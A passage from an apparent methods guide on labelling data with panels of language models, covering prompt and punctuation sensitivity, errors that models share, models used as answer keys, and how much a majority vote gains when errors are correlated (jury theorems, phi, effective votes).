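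Researchers can check for a mismatch between a model's definition and a dataset's before labelling anything. Casanova and colleagues asked each model to explain what makes a text toxic, and measured how closely the explanation resembled each dataset's definition. Models whose explanations were closer to a dataset's definition tended to be more accurate on that dataset (a correlation of 0.41 after allowing for differences between datasets). The correlation is too weak for this check to replace a test against human labels, but the check needs no labelled data and only a few prompts per model.

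### Whether people or stronger models are steadier

People's answers also depend on how a question is presented. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, gave the same ten versions of the instructions to five open-weight models and to crowd workers. The two tasks were to rate how offensive a text was and to name an emotion. They collected 100 answers per item from each model and ten from people, then measured how far each new version shifted the distribution of answers from the original's, on a scale where 0 means no difference.

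The average distance was 0.32 for people and 0.22 for models, but the figure for people is inflated because ten answers vary more by chance than a hundred do, so it does not show that people were less stable. The standard deviation of the distance across versions is more informative. It was 0.03 for people and 0.14 for models, so the choice of instructions affected people much less. Both groups' answers shifted when the set of labels changed, for example from words to a numerical scale. Typing errors and a reversed order of labels affected models more, while a request to be careful affected people more.

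The evidence is mixed on whether stronger models are less sensitive to prompt changes. Llama 3.3 70B was the least sensitive of the five models Li and colleagues tested, and in the Farsi experiment Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4o changed their labels less often than the open-weight models did. Yet Su and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B was no steadier than the 8B version when the separator changed, and that GPT-4o had the widest gap of all. On SciCite, GPT-5.1 lost 0.084 without the definitions, more than twice as much as GPT-5 mini. Size and general ability seem to help against rewording, but they don't protect against every format change. All these models are well behind the strongest of December 2026, so a team with a newer panel should measure that panel's sensitivity directly.

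### Punctuation in the prompt

Punctuation can affect a label through the prompt, through the item itself, or through the software that reads and compares the answers. The separators that Su and colleagues tested are the clearest example of an effect through the prompt. Punctuation within an ordinary instruction seems to matter less. Li and colleagues removed the quotation marks around the labels, added a colon before them, and replaced the commas between them with semicolons. They had classed these edits, like synonym changes, as neutral, and neutral edits generally changed the models' answers less than substantive edits did. They single out label order as an exception and, to a smaller extent, typing errors and capital letters in the labels. They did not test the punctuation edits on people.

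### Punctuation in the item

Punctuation within an item can change its meaning and therefore its correct label. *He called them "vermin"* may report an insult that the writer condemns, but without the quotation marks it is less clear that the writer rejects the word. Adding a question mark to "You're leaving" turns a statement into a question. In other cases the punctuation is irrelevant, as when someone leaves the full stop off a text message, and a good rater has to tell these cases apart.

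Models may find this difficult because they don't receive text as a sequence of characters. A program called a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or clusters of punctuation, and passes the model a number for each. A question mark can have its own token or share one with the quotation mark or line break after it. Straight and curly quotation marks usually become different tokens, although a reader may not notice the difference. A tiny edit can therefore replace a familiar token with a rare one or change where the neighbouring tokens begin and end. The input normally still contains the mark, but the model must have learned what that combination means. Tichý and colleagues suggest that trouble with units smaller than a token may limit models on tasks that split words into parts. None of the experiments described here links a wrong label to the tokeniser,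 so its role in labelling errors is plausible but unproven.

Models also tend to correct text without flagging the changes. They are trained mostly on standard text, so they are likely to produce the standard form of a word or sentence. In *Who Argues What?*, La Cava, Monea and Greco (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to mark names, places and other entities in transcripts of US election debates. The prompt told the model to insert tags and leave the text as it was. It occasionally capitalised speakers' names anyway, turned "MR. SM1TH" into "MR. SMITH", and very rarely rephrased something, such as changing "government" to "the government". The researchers caught these changes by comparing the output with the original transcript. They report no changes to punctuation by the model. Human annotators had also altered or dropped the original punctuation or wording in some of the older annotations that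 the project built on.

Tichý and colleagues found a similar problem in a task on early modern spelling. The best-scoring model changed "Iuppyter" to "Jupiter", even though the instructions were to modernise ordinary words and leave proper names alone. Such corrections are visible only when the model has to write out the text. When it returns just a label, nobody can see whether it treated an unpunctuated question as a question or supplied a missing quotation mark. These corrections help if the codebook is about what the writer meant, but do harm if the label depends on the exact text.

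The most recent evidence on irregular punctuation comes from the same study, in a task on the word "like" in informal British conversation. The models had to say what the word was doing in each of 115 extracts. In "Board games today are insane like I've my friends bought me", for example, "like" could belong to the clause before it or introduce what follows. A full stop after "insane" would settle the matter, but the transcript has none. (The gold label says that it organises the talk and belongs to neither side.)

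The best models were right about 95% of the time, compared with a reported 98% for expert annotators. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored below the much cheaper Gemini 3.5 Flash. Models of very different quality had trouble with the same distinctions. They mostly attached "like" to a neighbouring clause when it belonged to neither, or attached it to the wrong one. Tichý and colleagues think the errors are largely due to irregular punctuation and to speakers talking over each other. This is a reasonable explanation, but they never repaired the punctuation to see whether the errors went away. A model with 95% accuracy makes only about six errors on this set, so the pattern among the best models is based on very few items.

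Alhoshan, Ferrari and Zhao (2025), in *How Effective are Generative Large Language Models in Performing Requirements Classification?*, altered the punctuation of the items and found almost no effect. They had versions of Bloom, Gemma and Llama sort statements of what software must do into types such as usability or security, first with all punctuation removed and then with a full stop ending every statement. On yes-or-no questions, average precision was 0.47 without punctuation and 0.48 with the full stops, and average recall was 0.50 in both cases. Changing only the capitalisation of the labels gave the same scores.

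This is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks. A recall of 0.50 on yes-or-no questions is about what guessing would achieve, and a missing comma can't do much to lower the accuracy of a model that is already close to guessing. Averages can also stay the same while individual labels change, if as many go from wrong to right as from right to wrong. The final full stop of a software requirement rarely affects whether the requirement concerns security, so we can infer little from this result about tasks where quotation marks or question marks carry meaning.

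### Punctuation when software compares the answers

If the software treats "Not hateful." and "not hateful" as different answers, it splits the votes for that label, and the right label can lose. The usual solution is to normalise answers before counting them, by removing stray punctuation and ignoring capitals. Tichý and colleagues measured the benefit on a task where models had to give the dictionary form of Old English words. Their software treated certain spelling variants as equivalent, such as þ and ð, which Old English scribes used for the same sounds. In 13 runs, normalisation alone changed 563 answers, correcting 560 and making one correct answer wrong.

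When normalisation didn't produce a dictionary word, the software showed the model a list of similar words and asked it to try again. Subtracting the cases above from the paper's totals shows that these retries corrected 2,155 answers and made 219 correct answers wrong. Retrying was clearly worthwhile, but it spoiled far more correct answers per correction than a fixed rule did, because the model could switch to a different answer instead of only fixing the spelling.

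The gold labels need to be normalised as well as the answers. Some Old English labels listed two acceptable forms separated by a slash, such as "heofon/heofone", and an answer with only one of them counted as wrong. A fault like this penalises every member of a panel at once and can look like an error the models share. Normalisation can also hide real errors. In the early modern spelling task, the models had to preserve capitals and punctuation, so scoring software that ignored both would have missed any mistakes in them.

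### A punctuation test

A team can test its own panel with a few hundred items and some help from people.

1. Draw about 250 items at random from the data, and add some where punctuation seems likely to matter. For each one, make a copy with a single punctuation change, such as a missing full stop, missing quotation marks, or a full stop in place of a question mark. Use a script to confirm that the letters, numbers and word spacing are identical.

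2. Give both versions and the codebook to at least two people who have not seen any model's answers. Ask them whether the change should alter the label and, if so, what the new label should be. Set aside the pairs on which they disagree.

3. Run every model on each original twice and on each altered copy once, in separate requests with the same prompt and settings. The second run on the original is necessary because labels can change even when nothing else does. In repeated runs on the "like" task, DeepSeek V4 Pro agreed with itself only to a kappa of about 0.77 to 0.80, even with its randomness turned down to zero.

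4. On pairs where the label should stay the same, count how often it flips between the first original run and the copy, and compare this with how often it flips between the two original runs. On pairs where the label should change, count how often the model fails to give the new one. Do this for each model and then for the majority vote.

The number of items on which the majority vote changes shows whether the models tend to flip on the same items. Suppose three models agree on the labels of 200 original items, and each flips 12 of them when the punctuation changes, though the labels should stay the same. If the flips are independent, two or more models should flip on the same item, and so change the vote, in about 2 of the 200 cases. If the vote changes on 10, the models are reacting to the same edits, and adding more models of the same kind will not help much. It is worth checking which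 edits these are and whether the flips mostly go towards one label, since that would bias the whole dataset.

Even with zero flips in 200 pairs, the true flip rate could be as high as about 1.5%, or 1,500 changed labels in a dataset of 100,000. A model may also produce zero flips because it ignores punctuation altogether, and only the pairs where people changed the label can show this.

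## Errors that different models share

When most of the models in a panel mislabel the same item, the panel's vote is wrong too. These shared errors have two sources. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text by similar methods, so they may have the same misconceptions. The labelling pipeline also gives every model the same passages, definitions and rules, so a fault in any of these affects every model. The definition of hate that left out disability, for example, would also mislead a panel of students. Replacing one model with a less similar one may reduce shared misconceptions, but it doesn't fix a faulty definition.

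### How often models choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. Most of the data came from two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's and Stanford University's HELM, which publish each model's answers to multiple-choice exam questions. Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so the researchers took only the questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong option.

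| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Wrong options per question | 2 to 9, usually 9 | 3 |
| Same wrong answer if both pick a wrong option at random | 0.127 | 0.333 |
| Same wrong answer, average pair | 0.423 | 0.60 |
| Pairs above the random rate | 100% | 97.5% |

Some pairs of models made nearly identical errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company has announced any connection between them. A panel with both would in effect count one vote twice.

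Kim and colleagues then ran a regression to see which pairs of models make the same errors most often. On HELM, it predicts that two models of average accuracy from different companies will give the same wrong answer to 60% of the questions they both get wrong. The prediction rises to about 74% if each model is one standard deviation more accurate than average. Having the same developer adds only 2 percentage points. Accuracy matters less on the Hugging Face leaderboard, where the same increase raises the prediction from about 40% to 45%, while a shared developer adds 6.6 points and a shared base architecture adds 7.6. In both datasets, more accurate models made more similar errors even after the regression allowed for who made them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure, which also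 uses the probabilities that models assign to each option.

These models are now old, but newer ones behave similarly. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), fifteen frontier models were all wrong on the same 16 of 480 questions, far more than the correlation between pairs of models would predict. Using only one model per provider did not eliminate this excess. A smaller, exploratory check in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that GPT and Claude models shared more wrong answers than expected by chance, but only for the two smaller of the three Claude models.

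### Why the rates overstate what models share

The random rates in the table are too low for a fair comparison. They are calculated as if a model that doesn't know the answer is equally likely to pick any wrong option, but people who write exams include wrong options that look right. Even two students who had never spoken would pick the same wrong option on more than a third of the questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, which also affects the measure used by Goel and colleagues.

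Wrong answer keys could also produce the link with accuracy on their own. Suppose the key is wrong on 5 questions in 100. Two models that know every answer would be marked wrong on those 5 and give the same answer to each, so their rate of agreement on errors would be 100%. Weaker models would also make real errors, which would lower their rate. This probably explains part of the trend that Kim and colleagues found, though their data can't show how much.

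Faulty answer keys are common, as the relabelling studies showed, and joint failures can expose them. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a test of models on statistics exams, includes a manual check of every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. Two of the 25 keys in a high-school exam were wrong. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) used the answers of 114 models to about 19,000 questions to flag those where stronger models match the key less often than weaker ones do. Of the flagged questions, 81% had a wrong or debatable key, compared with 3% of the rest. Those percentages rest mostly on the verdict of GPT-5.4, which weighed the judgments of several other strong models, so they also depend on model consensus. Still, anyone who counts shared errors should have people check a sample of the keys first.

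With only two labels, the measure breaks down altogether. If two raters are both wrong on a yes-or-no question, they have necessarily given the same wrong answer, so what matters is how often their errors fall on the same items. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, split that rate into two parts:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

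Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. If two models are each wrong on 20% of items and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4%. A correlation of 0.3 adds 4.8 percentage points, raising the share to 8.8%.

The formula explains why mixing model families may help little. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models judge whether claims were true, using simple classifiers called probes to read the verdicts from the models' internal activations. Errors were less correlated in pairs from different families than in pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36). But both models in a cross-family pair accepted the same false claim almost as often as both models in a same-family pair (8.9% of false claims against 9.8%), and slightly more often with another type of probe. The rate ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, and family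 was a poor predictor of how often two models would fail together.

### A model as the answer key

Shared errors distort rankings when researchers score models against another model's answers. Kim and colleagues treated the answers of each company's most accurate model as correct, then compared every other model's score with its true accuracy. The scores were too high for models less accurate than the reference model, especially those from the same company, and too low for more accurate ones.

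A model gains a point whenever it makes the same mistake as the key, and loses one whenever it is right where the key is wrong:

measured accuracy = true accuracy + same mistake as the key − right where the key is wrong

Suppose the key is right on 80 of 100 questions and a model is right on 70, including 2 that the key gets wrong. The model also repeats 12 of the key's 20 mistakes. It then matches the key on 68 right answers and 12 wrong ones, for a score of 80. A perfect model would also score 80, because it would match the key only where the key is right. The two models would therefore tie in the ranking, even though the first is wrong on 30 questions.

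The same thing happens when the answer key is a panel's majority vote, as when AI-CROWD scores its models, because the mistakes that win the vote are the ones other models are most likely to make too.

A judge that decides whether answers are correct without an answer key has a similar bias. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' free-text answers to hard exam questions, and measured each model's accuracy on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Qwen2.5 72B ranked the smaller Qwen2.5 7B above Llama 3.1 70B, rating them correct on 71% and 67% of questions, although they got 41% and 51% right on the multiple-choice version. All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65).

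Some published benchmarks already contain answer keys of this kind. *RewardBench 2* tests reward models, which score a chatbot's answers and so guide its training. For its 475 prompts on factual accuracy, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) had two language models judge each answer independently, kept the label if both agreed, and spot-checked some of the results. For the 183 mathematics prompts, a majority vote of models selected the candidate answers, but people then verified every one. The mathematics procedure is much safer. If both judges of factual accuracy make the same error, the benchmark will give higher scores to reward models that make it too, and spot checks will probably miss most such cases.

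A model's high score on a benchmark may partly reflect agreement with the benchmark's errors. The top scorer in Malik and colleagues' results, Skywork-Reward-V2 (the version built on Llama 8B), matched the answer key on 78% of the preference-benchmark items that Land and Bikel had identified as mislabelled, compared with 38% for similar models. Land and Bikel suggest that the model's training data overlapped with the benchmarks or that its developers tuned it too closely to them. The response data aren't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

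### What models have in common

Researchers have proposed several reasons why models from different companies make similar errors, but have tested few of them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) lists overlapping training text, similar training on human feedback, and the transformer architecture that nearly all language models use. It reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions.

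Those correlations overstate how much the models' mistakes overlap, because each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. If several forecasters each give a 50% chance of heads on every toss of a fair coin, their errors correlate perfectly, though none of them believes anything false. Kim and colleagues' third dataset has a milder version of the problem. They had 20 models rate how well résumés fit job descriptions, subtracted a human rating from each model's rating, and found that the differences correlated at about 0.65 for a typical pair of models from different companies. A careless human rating shifts both models' differences in the same direction, so it counts as a shared error.

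The training objective explains some of the errors that models share. During pretraining, a model learns to reproduce the statistical patterns of its text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a mathematical argument that this leads to errors even if the text contains none, because some facts follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Two models trained on similar text would then tend to fail on the same rare facts. But the argument doesn't explain why they would invent the same wrong birthday, which would require something that leads both to the same answer, such as a popular misconception in the text.

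There is also indirect evidence that models trained to write alike make similar errors. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. They measured how similar the models' writing was by compressing answers in pairs, since texts with similar structure take up less space when compressed together, and corrected for length and character frequency. Pairs of models with more dissimilar writing chose the same wrong answer less often on all ten benchmarks, though the relationship was modest (average partial correlation −0.22). Differences in the meaning of the answers did not predict fewer shared wrong answers once differences in structure were held constant. Tieman and Markou calculated the chance rate for each question from the other 36 models' wrong answers, which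 accounts for tempting wrong options but also removes errors that all the models share. The result therefore shows which pairs are unusually alike, not how much models share errors overall.

In labelling tasks, models may also share errors because they draw the line between two labels in a different place from people. On the ChaosNLI items that all nine of Kohli's models got wrong, 51% of the mistakes were choices of "contradiction", although it is the right label for only 16.5% of the items. A shared threshold like this helps explain why nine models can be worth only about two independent votes.

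In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested whether decision models make different mistakes from language models when used as judges. A decision model returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text, so unlike a language model, it can't reason its way to a verdict. They compared two decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three language models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. All five applied the same written criteria to essays, dialogues and chatbot answers that people had already rated.

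From each of the seven datasets with graded scales, the researchers took the decision model's 12 most confident errors. The three language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%). The expected figure was 50.3%, based on how often each language model gave that wrong answer to other texts with the same criterion and human label. They repeated the Decider's wrong answer in 86.5% of verdicts, against an expected 47.9%. The same vendors' more expensive models repeated 94.8% of Jev's confident errors and 79.8% of the Decider's. On all seven datasets, the language models also agreed with each other more than with the human labels.

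The decision models may be less different than they appear. The Decider is a modified version of the language model Qwen3.8 27B, and its training code uses GPT-5.6 Sol, a model in the same family as Luna, to label some of the data. TypeSafe has not disclosed what Jev was trained on. Some of the human labels are also doubtful. In the six datasets with several raters per item, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors involved items the raters disagreed on. Repeated errors on items where the raters were unanimous are harder to attribute to doubtful labels.

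Rao and Callison-Burch consider several causes, including an overly literal reading of the criteria, shared training data, a reluctance to give top marks, and rating conventions that the raters knew but the judges did not. They conclude that they can't distinguish these causes with their data. The last cause would lie in the judges' instructions rather than in the models, because the human raters worked from each benchmark's own instructions, whereas the judges read criteria that the researchers had rewritten. On a set of essays by English learners, people put 36.3% of the ratings at levels 4 and 5, but Jev and the three language models each put at most 4.2% there. If the rewritten criteria left out what earns a 4, untrained people reading them might be just as severe, and the researchers suggest testing this. However, missing conventions can't be the whole explanation, because in one of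 its modes the Decider matched the essay labels about as well as a human rater did.

### What the pipeline imposes on every model

The order of the answer options is a simple example of a pipeline effect. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, gave 24 models the same 500 questions four times, moving the correct answer to a different letter each time. The models tended to get questions right or wrong together according to the letter of the correct answer rather than the content of the question. This was the strongest pattern after general ability, and most of it came from one small model, Llama 3.2 1B, which answered "A" 81% of the time. Without the rotation, its errors would have looked like gaps in knowledge. A second experiment, with single models, showed that a model also tends to get questions right or wrong together when they share a random seed or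 a set of solved examples.

*When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (Gun, 2026) covers a much larger case from accounting, with 15,600 annual reports that US companies filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission between 2000 and 2025. The label records whether a report states a numerical limit in a debt covenant (a condition the borrower has to meet), such as a maximum leverage ratio of 4 to 1. Keyword rules selected passages, typically about 12% of a document. Four open-weight models (two versions of Gemma 4, Qwen 3.6 and Nemotron 3 Super) read the same passages under the same prompt, and software then discarded any finding that failed certain checks.

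Gun splits each output into the target value Y, which is the right answer under the researcher's definition, a common error c that affects every system, and an error e that belongs to one system. For two systems a and b, subtracting one output from the other gives

Zₐ = Y + c + eₐ and Z_b = Y + c + e_b

Zₐ − Z_b = eₐ − e_b

An error that two models share cancels out when one model's answer is subtracted from the other's. The same happens with yes-or-no labels, where an error flips the answer instead of adding to it. A shared error flips both answers, so the models disagree exactly when only one of them has an error of its own. The true value cancels too, so agreement by itself gives no information about the truth. This follows from algebra and holds for any pipeline, but the size of the shared error has to be measured.

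Gun measured the effect of one shared rule by changing it and leaving every model output as it was. The original rule counted only covenants in the main body of the report. The new one also counted those in loan agreements attached as exhibits. Under the original rule, each system flagged 20% to 22% of reports. The new rule raised each system's share by 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points, but disagreement between any two systems changed by at most 0.3 points.

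The smaller Gemma model and Nemotron are one example of how this happens. Gemma flagged 476 more reports and Nemotron 448 more, but 384 of these were the same reports, on which the two systems went from agreeing on "no" to agreeing on "yes". The change created 102 new disagreements and resolved 54 old ones, so disagreements rose by only 48 among 15,600 reports despite the large change in the labels.

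Chance-corrected measures did not help either, because Cohen's kappa rose for all six pairs while Gwet's AC1 fell for all six. Both depend on how common each label is, which the new rule had changed. A researcher who looked only at kappa would have concluded that the labels had become slightly more reliable.

The choice of rule also affected a substantive finding. When only the main body was counted, the share of reports with a covenant limit rose by about 13 percentage points between 2000–2006 and 2020–2025. When exhibits were included, it rose by under 8 points. All four systems showed the larger increase under the first rule and the smaller one under the second.

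Some shared rules do show up as disagreement. One software check discarded limits that a system had tagged as unrelated to debt, such as regulators' capital requirements for banks. When Gun switched this check off, disagreement fell by 1.7 to 2.9 points, because the systems had often tagged the same clause differently and the check had turned those differences into different labels. The check also caused shared errors, changing all four answers to "no" in 56 reports, all of which contained a covenant limit.

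Gun had two stronger language models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, read a sample of reports in full to find errors that the four systems' agreement had hidden. The two models found a covenant limit in 16 of the sampled reports that all four systems had labelled "no", and Gun traced each miss to its cause.

| Why all four systems missed the limit | Reports |
|---|---|
| The prompt did not ask for that kind of clause | 8 |
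| The keyword rules did not select the passage | 5 |
| The limit was a formula, and the software accepted only plain numbers | 2 |
| All four systems found the clause, but it ran across a page break and the software rejected their quotations | 1 |

None of the 16 misses occurred because the systems simply overlooked a clause that the prompt asked for. Another model in the same pipeline would very likely have missed all 16. The largest group, eight "no" labels, is a codebook problem, since Gun's definition of a covenant limit was wider than the prompt's. Those labels would be correct under a narrower definition.

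The table does not rule out misconceptions shared by the models. The two readers worked outside the pipeline, so they could catch what its rules had hidden, but they are also language models. If they misread a clause in the same way as the four systems, the report would be counted as a correct "no". Gun labelled 40 clauses by hand as a partial check and otherwise stepped in mainly where the readers disagreed or the definition was unclear.

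In a separate test, Gun gave passages from 500 documents to twelve decision models, with the Anthropic reader's answers as the reference. The median pair of models was wrong on the same document 5.5 times as often as it would have been if their errors were independent. This could reflect shared misconceptions, difficult documents or mistakes by the reader. Gun checked 11 documents on which all twelve models had contradicted the reader. The models had missed a covenant in two, the reader was wrong in seven, and two were unclear.

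Gun recommends that researchers who change a pipeline rule report how many labels two systems switch together, as well as the change in disagreement. This takes little extra work when the rule applies after the models have answered, because nobody has to run them again. The count shows how much of a rule's effect the systems share. To find out which version of the rule gives the right labels, someone has to read the original documents, including some on which every model agreed.

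## What a majority vote gains when errors are correlated

The best-known argument for majority voting is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a group choosing between two answers, one of which is correct. The theorem assumes that each member has the same probability of choosing correctly, that this probability is above one half, and that the members err independently, so learning that one of them is wrong gives no information about whether the others are. Under these assumptions, a larger group's majority is more likely to be right than a smaller group's (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Jury Theorems* presents this as the first and simplest of many such results.

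For a group of nine, the majority is right when five, six, seven, eight or nine members are right. If each is right 68% of the time, the probabilities of those five outcomes add up to

0.192 + 0.272 + 0.248 + 0.132 + 0.031 = 0.875

so nine mediocre voters make a fairly good jury, right about 87% of the time. Three such voters would reach 76%, and 25 would reach 97%.

Most of this gain depends on voters being independent, which is hard to achieve. In their handbook chapter *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that voters' independence and competence are in tension. Language models are an example, since they become competent by learning from much of the same text. Dietrich and Spiekermann think the conclusion that huge groups are infallible rests on unjustified premises, but they defend the weaker conclusion that larger groups are more reliable.

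### When every model is wrong on the same items

Suppose all the models in a panel are wrong together on 10% of items, perhaps because the codebook omits a rule. On the other 90%, each model is right 80% of the time and errs independently. A single model is then right on 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of all items. A majority vote of nine models is right on 98% of the items outside the shared 10%, or 0.9 × 0.98 = 88% of all items. Adding models can raise the 98% towards 100%, but it can't correct the shared errors, so no panel can exceed 90%.

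| Voters | All errors independent, each voter 72% accurate | Wrong together on 10%, independent on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.0% | 72.0% |
| 3 | 80.9% | 80.6% |
| 9 | 92.4% | 88.2% |
| 25 | 99.0% | 90.0% |

With three voters, the shared errors cost almost nothing. Their main effect is to make further voters useless.

A majority vote, like any method that picks one of the models' answers, must fail whenever all the models are wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, 67 models were all wrong on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%, so no vote among them could exceed 94.8% accuracy. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between every pair of language models predicted that they would all fail on only 2.3% of the problems. Correlations between pairs cannot determine how often all the models on a panel are wrong together, so researchers have to count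 those failures on items with known answers.

Shared errors need not be all-or-nothing. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, assume that each item has a hidden difficulty that raises or lowers every model's chance of error at once. If all the models have the same accuracy a, and the hidden scores behind their answers have the same correlation r, the error rate of an ever-larger panel settles at

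Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a) / √r)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For models that are 80% accurate with r = 0.5, the limit is about 12%. Even the best possible rule for combining the votes cannot go lower.

### Phi and the effective number of votes

The usual measure of shared error between two models is the phi coefficient, which is the correlation ρ in the formula from Gorbett and colleagues. To calculate it, mark each item 1 if a model got it wrong and 0 if it got it right, and take the ordinary correlation between the two models' columns of marks. Rearranging that formula, with error rates p₁ and p₂, gives

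φ = (share both got wrong − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Phi (φ) is 0 when two models' errors are independent and 1 when the two models are wrong on exactly the same items. In the example with a shared 10%, each model is wrong on 28% of items and any two are both wrong on 13.6%, so φ = (0.136 − 0.0784) / 0.2016 ≈ 0.29.

The Kish formula turns the average phi of a panel of k models into an effective number of votes:

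effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

It comes from survey statistics, where neighbours tend to give similar answers and a thousand interviews may therefore carry the information of a few hundred. Suppose we take the share of the panel that is right on each item. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of that share as

p(1 − p)/k × (1 + (k − 1)φ)

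where p is the accuracy of each model. For n independent voters it would be p(1 − p)/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the Kish formula. As k grows, the result approaches 1/φ, so a panel with an average phi of 0.4 can never be worth more than 2.5 votes by this measure.

The formula describes the variance of an average, not the accuracy of a majority vote. By this formula, the nine models in the example are equivalent to 2.7 independent votes, yet their majority is right 88% of the time, compared with 81% for three independent voters with the same individual accuracy. Matching the nine models would take between five and seven independent voters.

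Two panels can have the same phi but very different majority votes. For example, suppose three models are each wrong on 20 of 100 items, and each pair is wrong together on 8.

| Of 100 items | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| All three models wrong | 8 | 0 |
| Exactly two wrong | 0 | 24 |
| Exactly one wrong | 36 | 12 |
| None wrong | 56 | 64 |
| **Majority vote wrong** | **8** | **24** |

In both panels, phi is 0.25 for every pair and the Kish formula gives 2 effective votes. But panel A's vote is 92% accurate, better than the 89.6% that three independent voters would reach, while panel B's is 76% accurate, worse than any of its members. In panel A, whenever two members are wrong on an item, the third is too, which does no extra harm because two wrong votes already decide the majority. In panel B, only two members are ever wrong on the same item, so the shared errors are spread over more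 items and the panel gets each of those items wrong.

Very high correlations leave little room for such differences. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models predicted the direction of share prices. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, equivalent to 1.03 effective votes. Their majority vote was right 59.9% of the time, about as often as one model alone. If their errors had been independent, it would have been right 64.9% of the time.

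### Nine judges, two effective votes

Kohli's study of May 2026 applied the Kish formula to nine models from seven families: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. All are well behind the strongest models of December 2026. The models labelled 1,000 items from each of the three ChaosNLI sources, split equally among items with low, moderate and high human disagreement. An error was any label that differed from the most common choice of the 100 human annotators. The models also picked the better of two chatbot answers for 1,000 items from RewardBench, which specifies the correct choice.

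| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average phi | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 | 0.440 |
| Effective votes (Kish) | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Accuracy of the nine-model vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single model | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Predicted vote if errors were independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |
| Shortfall, in percentage points | 22.0 | 14.0 | 7.6 | 6.8 |

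On the three ChaosNLI tasks, the majority vote fell about 8 to 22 points short of what independent voters would have achieved. It beat the best single model only on MNLI, by two items in a thousand.

The predicted accuracies come from a simulation. Kohli recorded how often each model confused each pair of labels, separately for items with low, medium and high human disagreement, and then drew each model's vote independently from those frequencies. The models averaged about 68% on MNLI, and the jury theorem gives 87% for nine voters of that accuracy. The simulation gives 94%, mainly because MNLI has three labels, so wrong votes can split between two of them and the right label can win with four votes of nine.

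Unanimous votes were also less reliable than independent errors would imply. All nine models agreed on 319 MNLI items, and 9.1% of those labels were wrong according to the human reference, compared with an expected 0.02%.

The effective number of votes on MNLI stayed between 2.15 and 2.18 when Kohli reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the labels or raised the temperature to 0.5. When the models reasoned in writing before answering, it fell to 1.94, and the accuracy of the vote fell to 69.2%. Mixing developers made little difference. Pairs from the same family had a phi of about 0.44 and pairs from different families 0.39, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different families, with Claude and Gemini highest at 0.60. Adding models beyond the first few also made little difference. Five models gave 1.96 effective votes on average, and by the formula an unlimited number with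 the same phi would give 2.56.

### Testing the "two votes" result

The 22-point shortfall on MNLI exaggerates what better models could gain, because the human reference is unstable. A second group of a hundred people reproduced the first group's majority on only 86% of MNLI items. A panel might do somewhat better, since the second group's majority also had sampling noise, but 94% is probably out of reach for any panel, even one with independent members. The problem is smaller on the other two ChaosNLI tasks.

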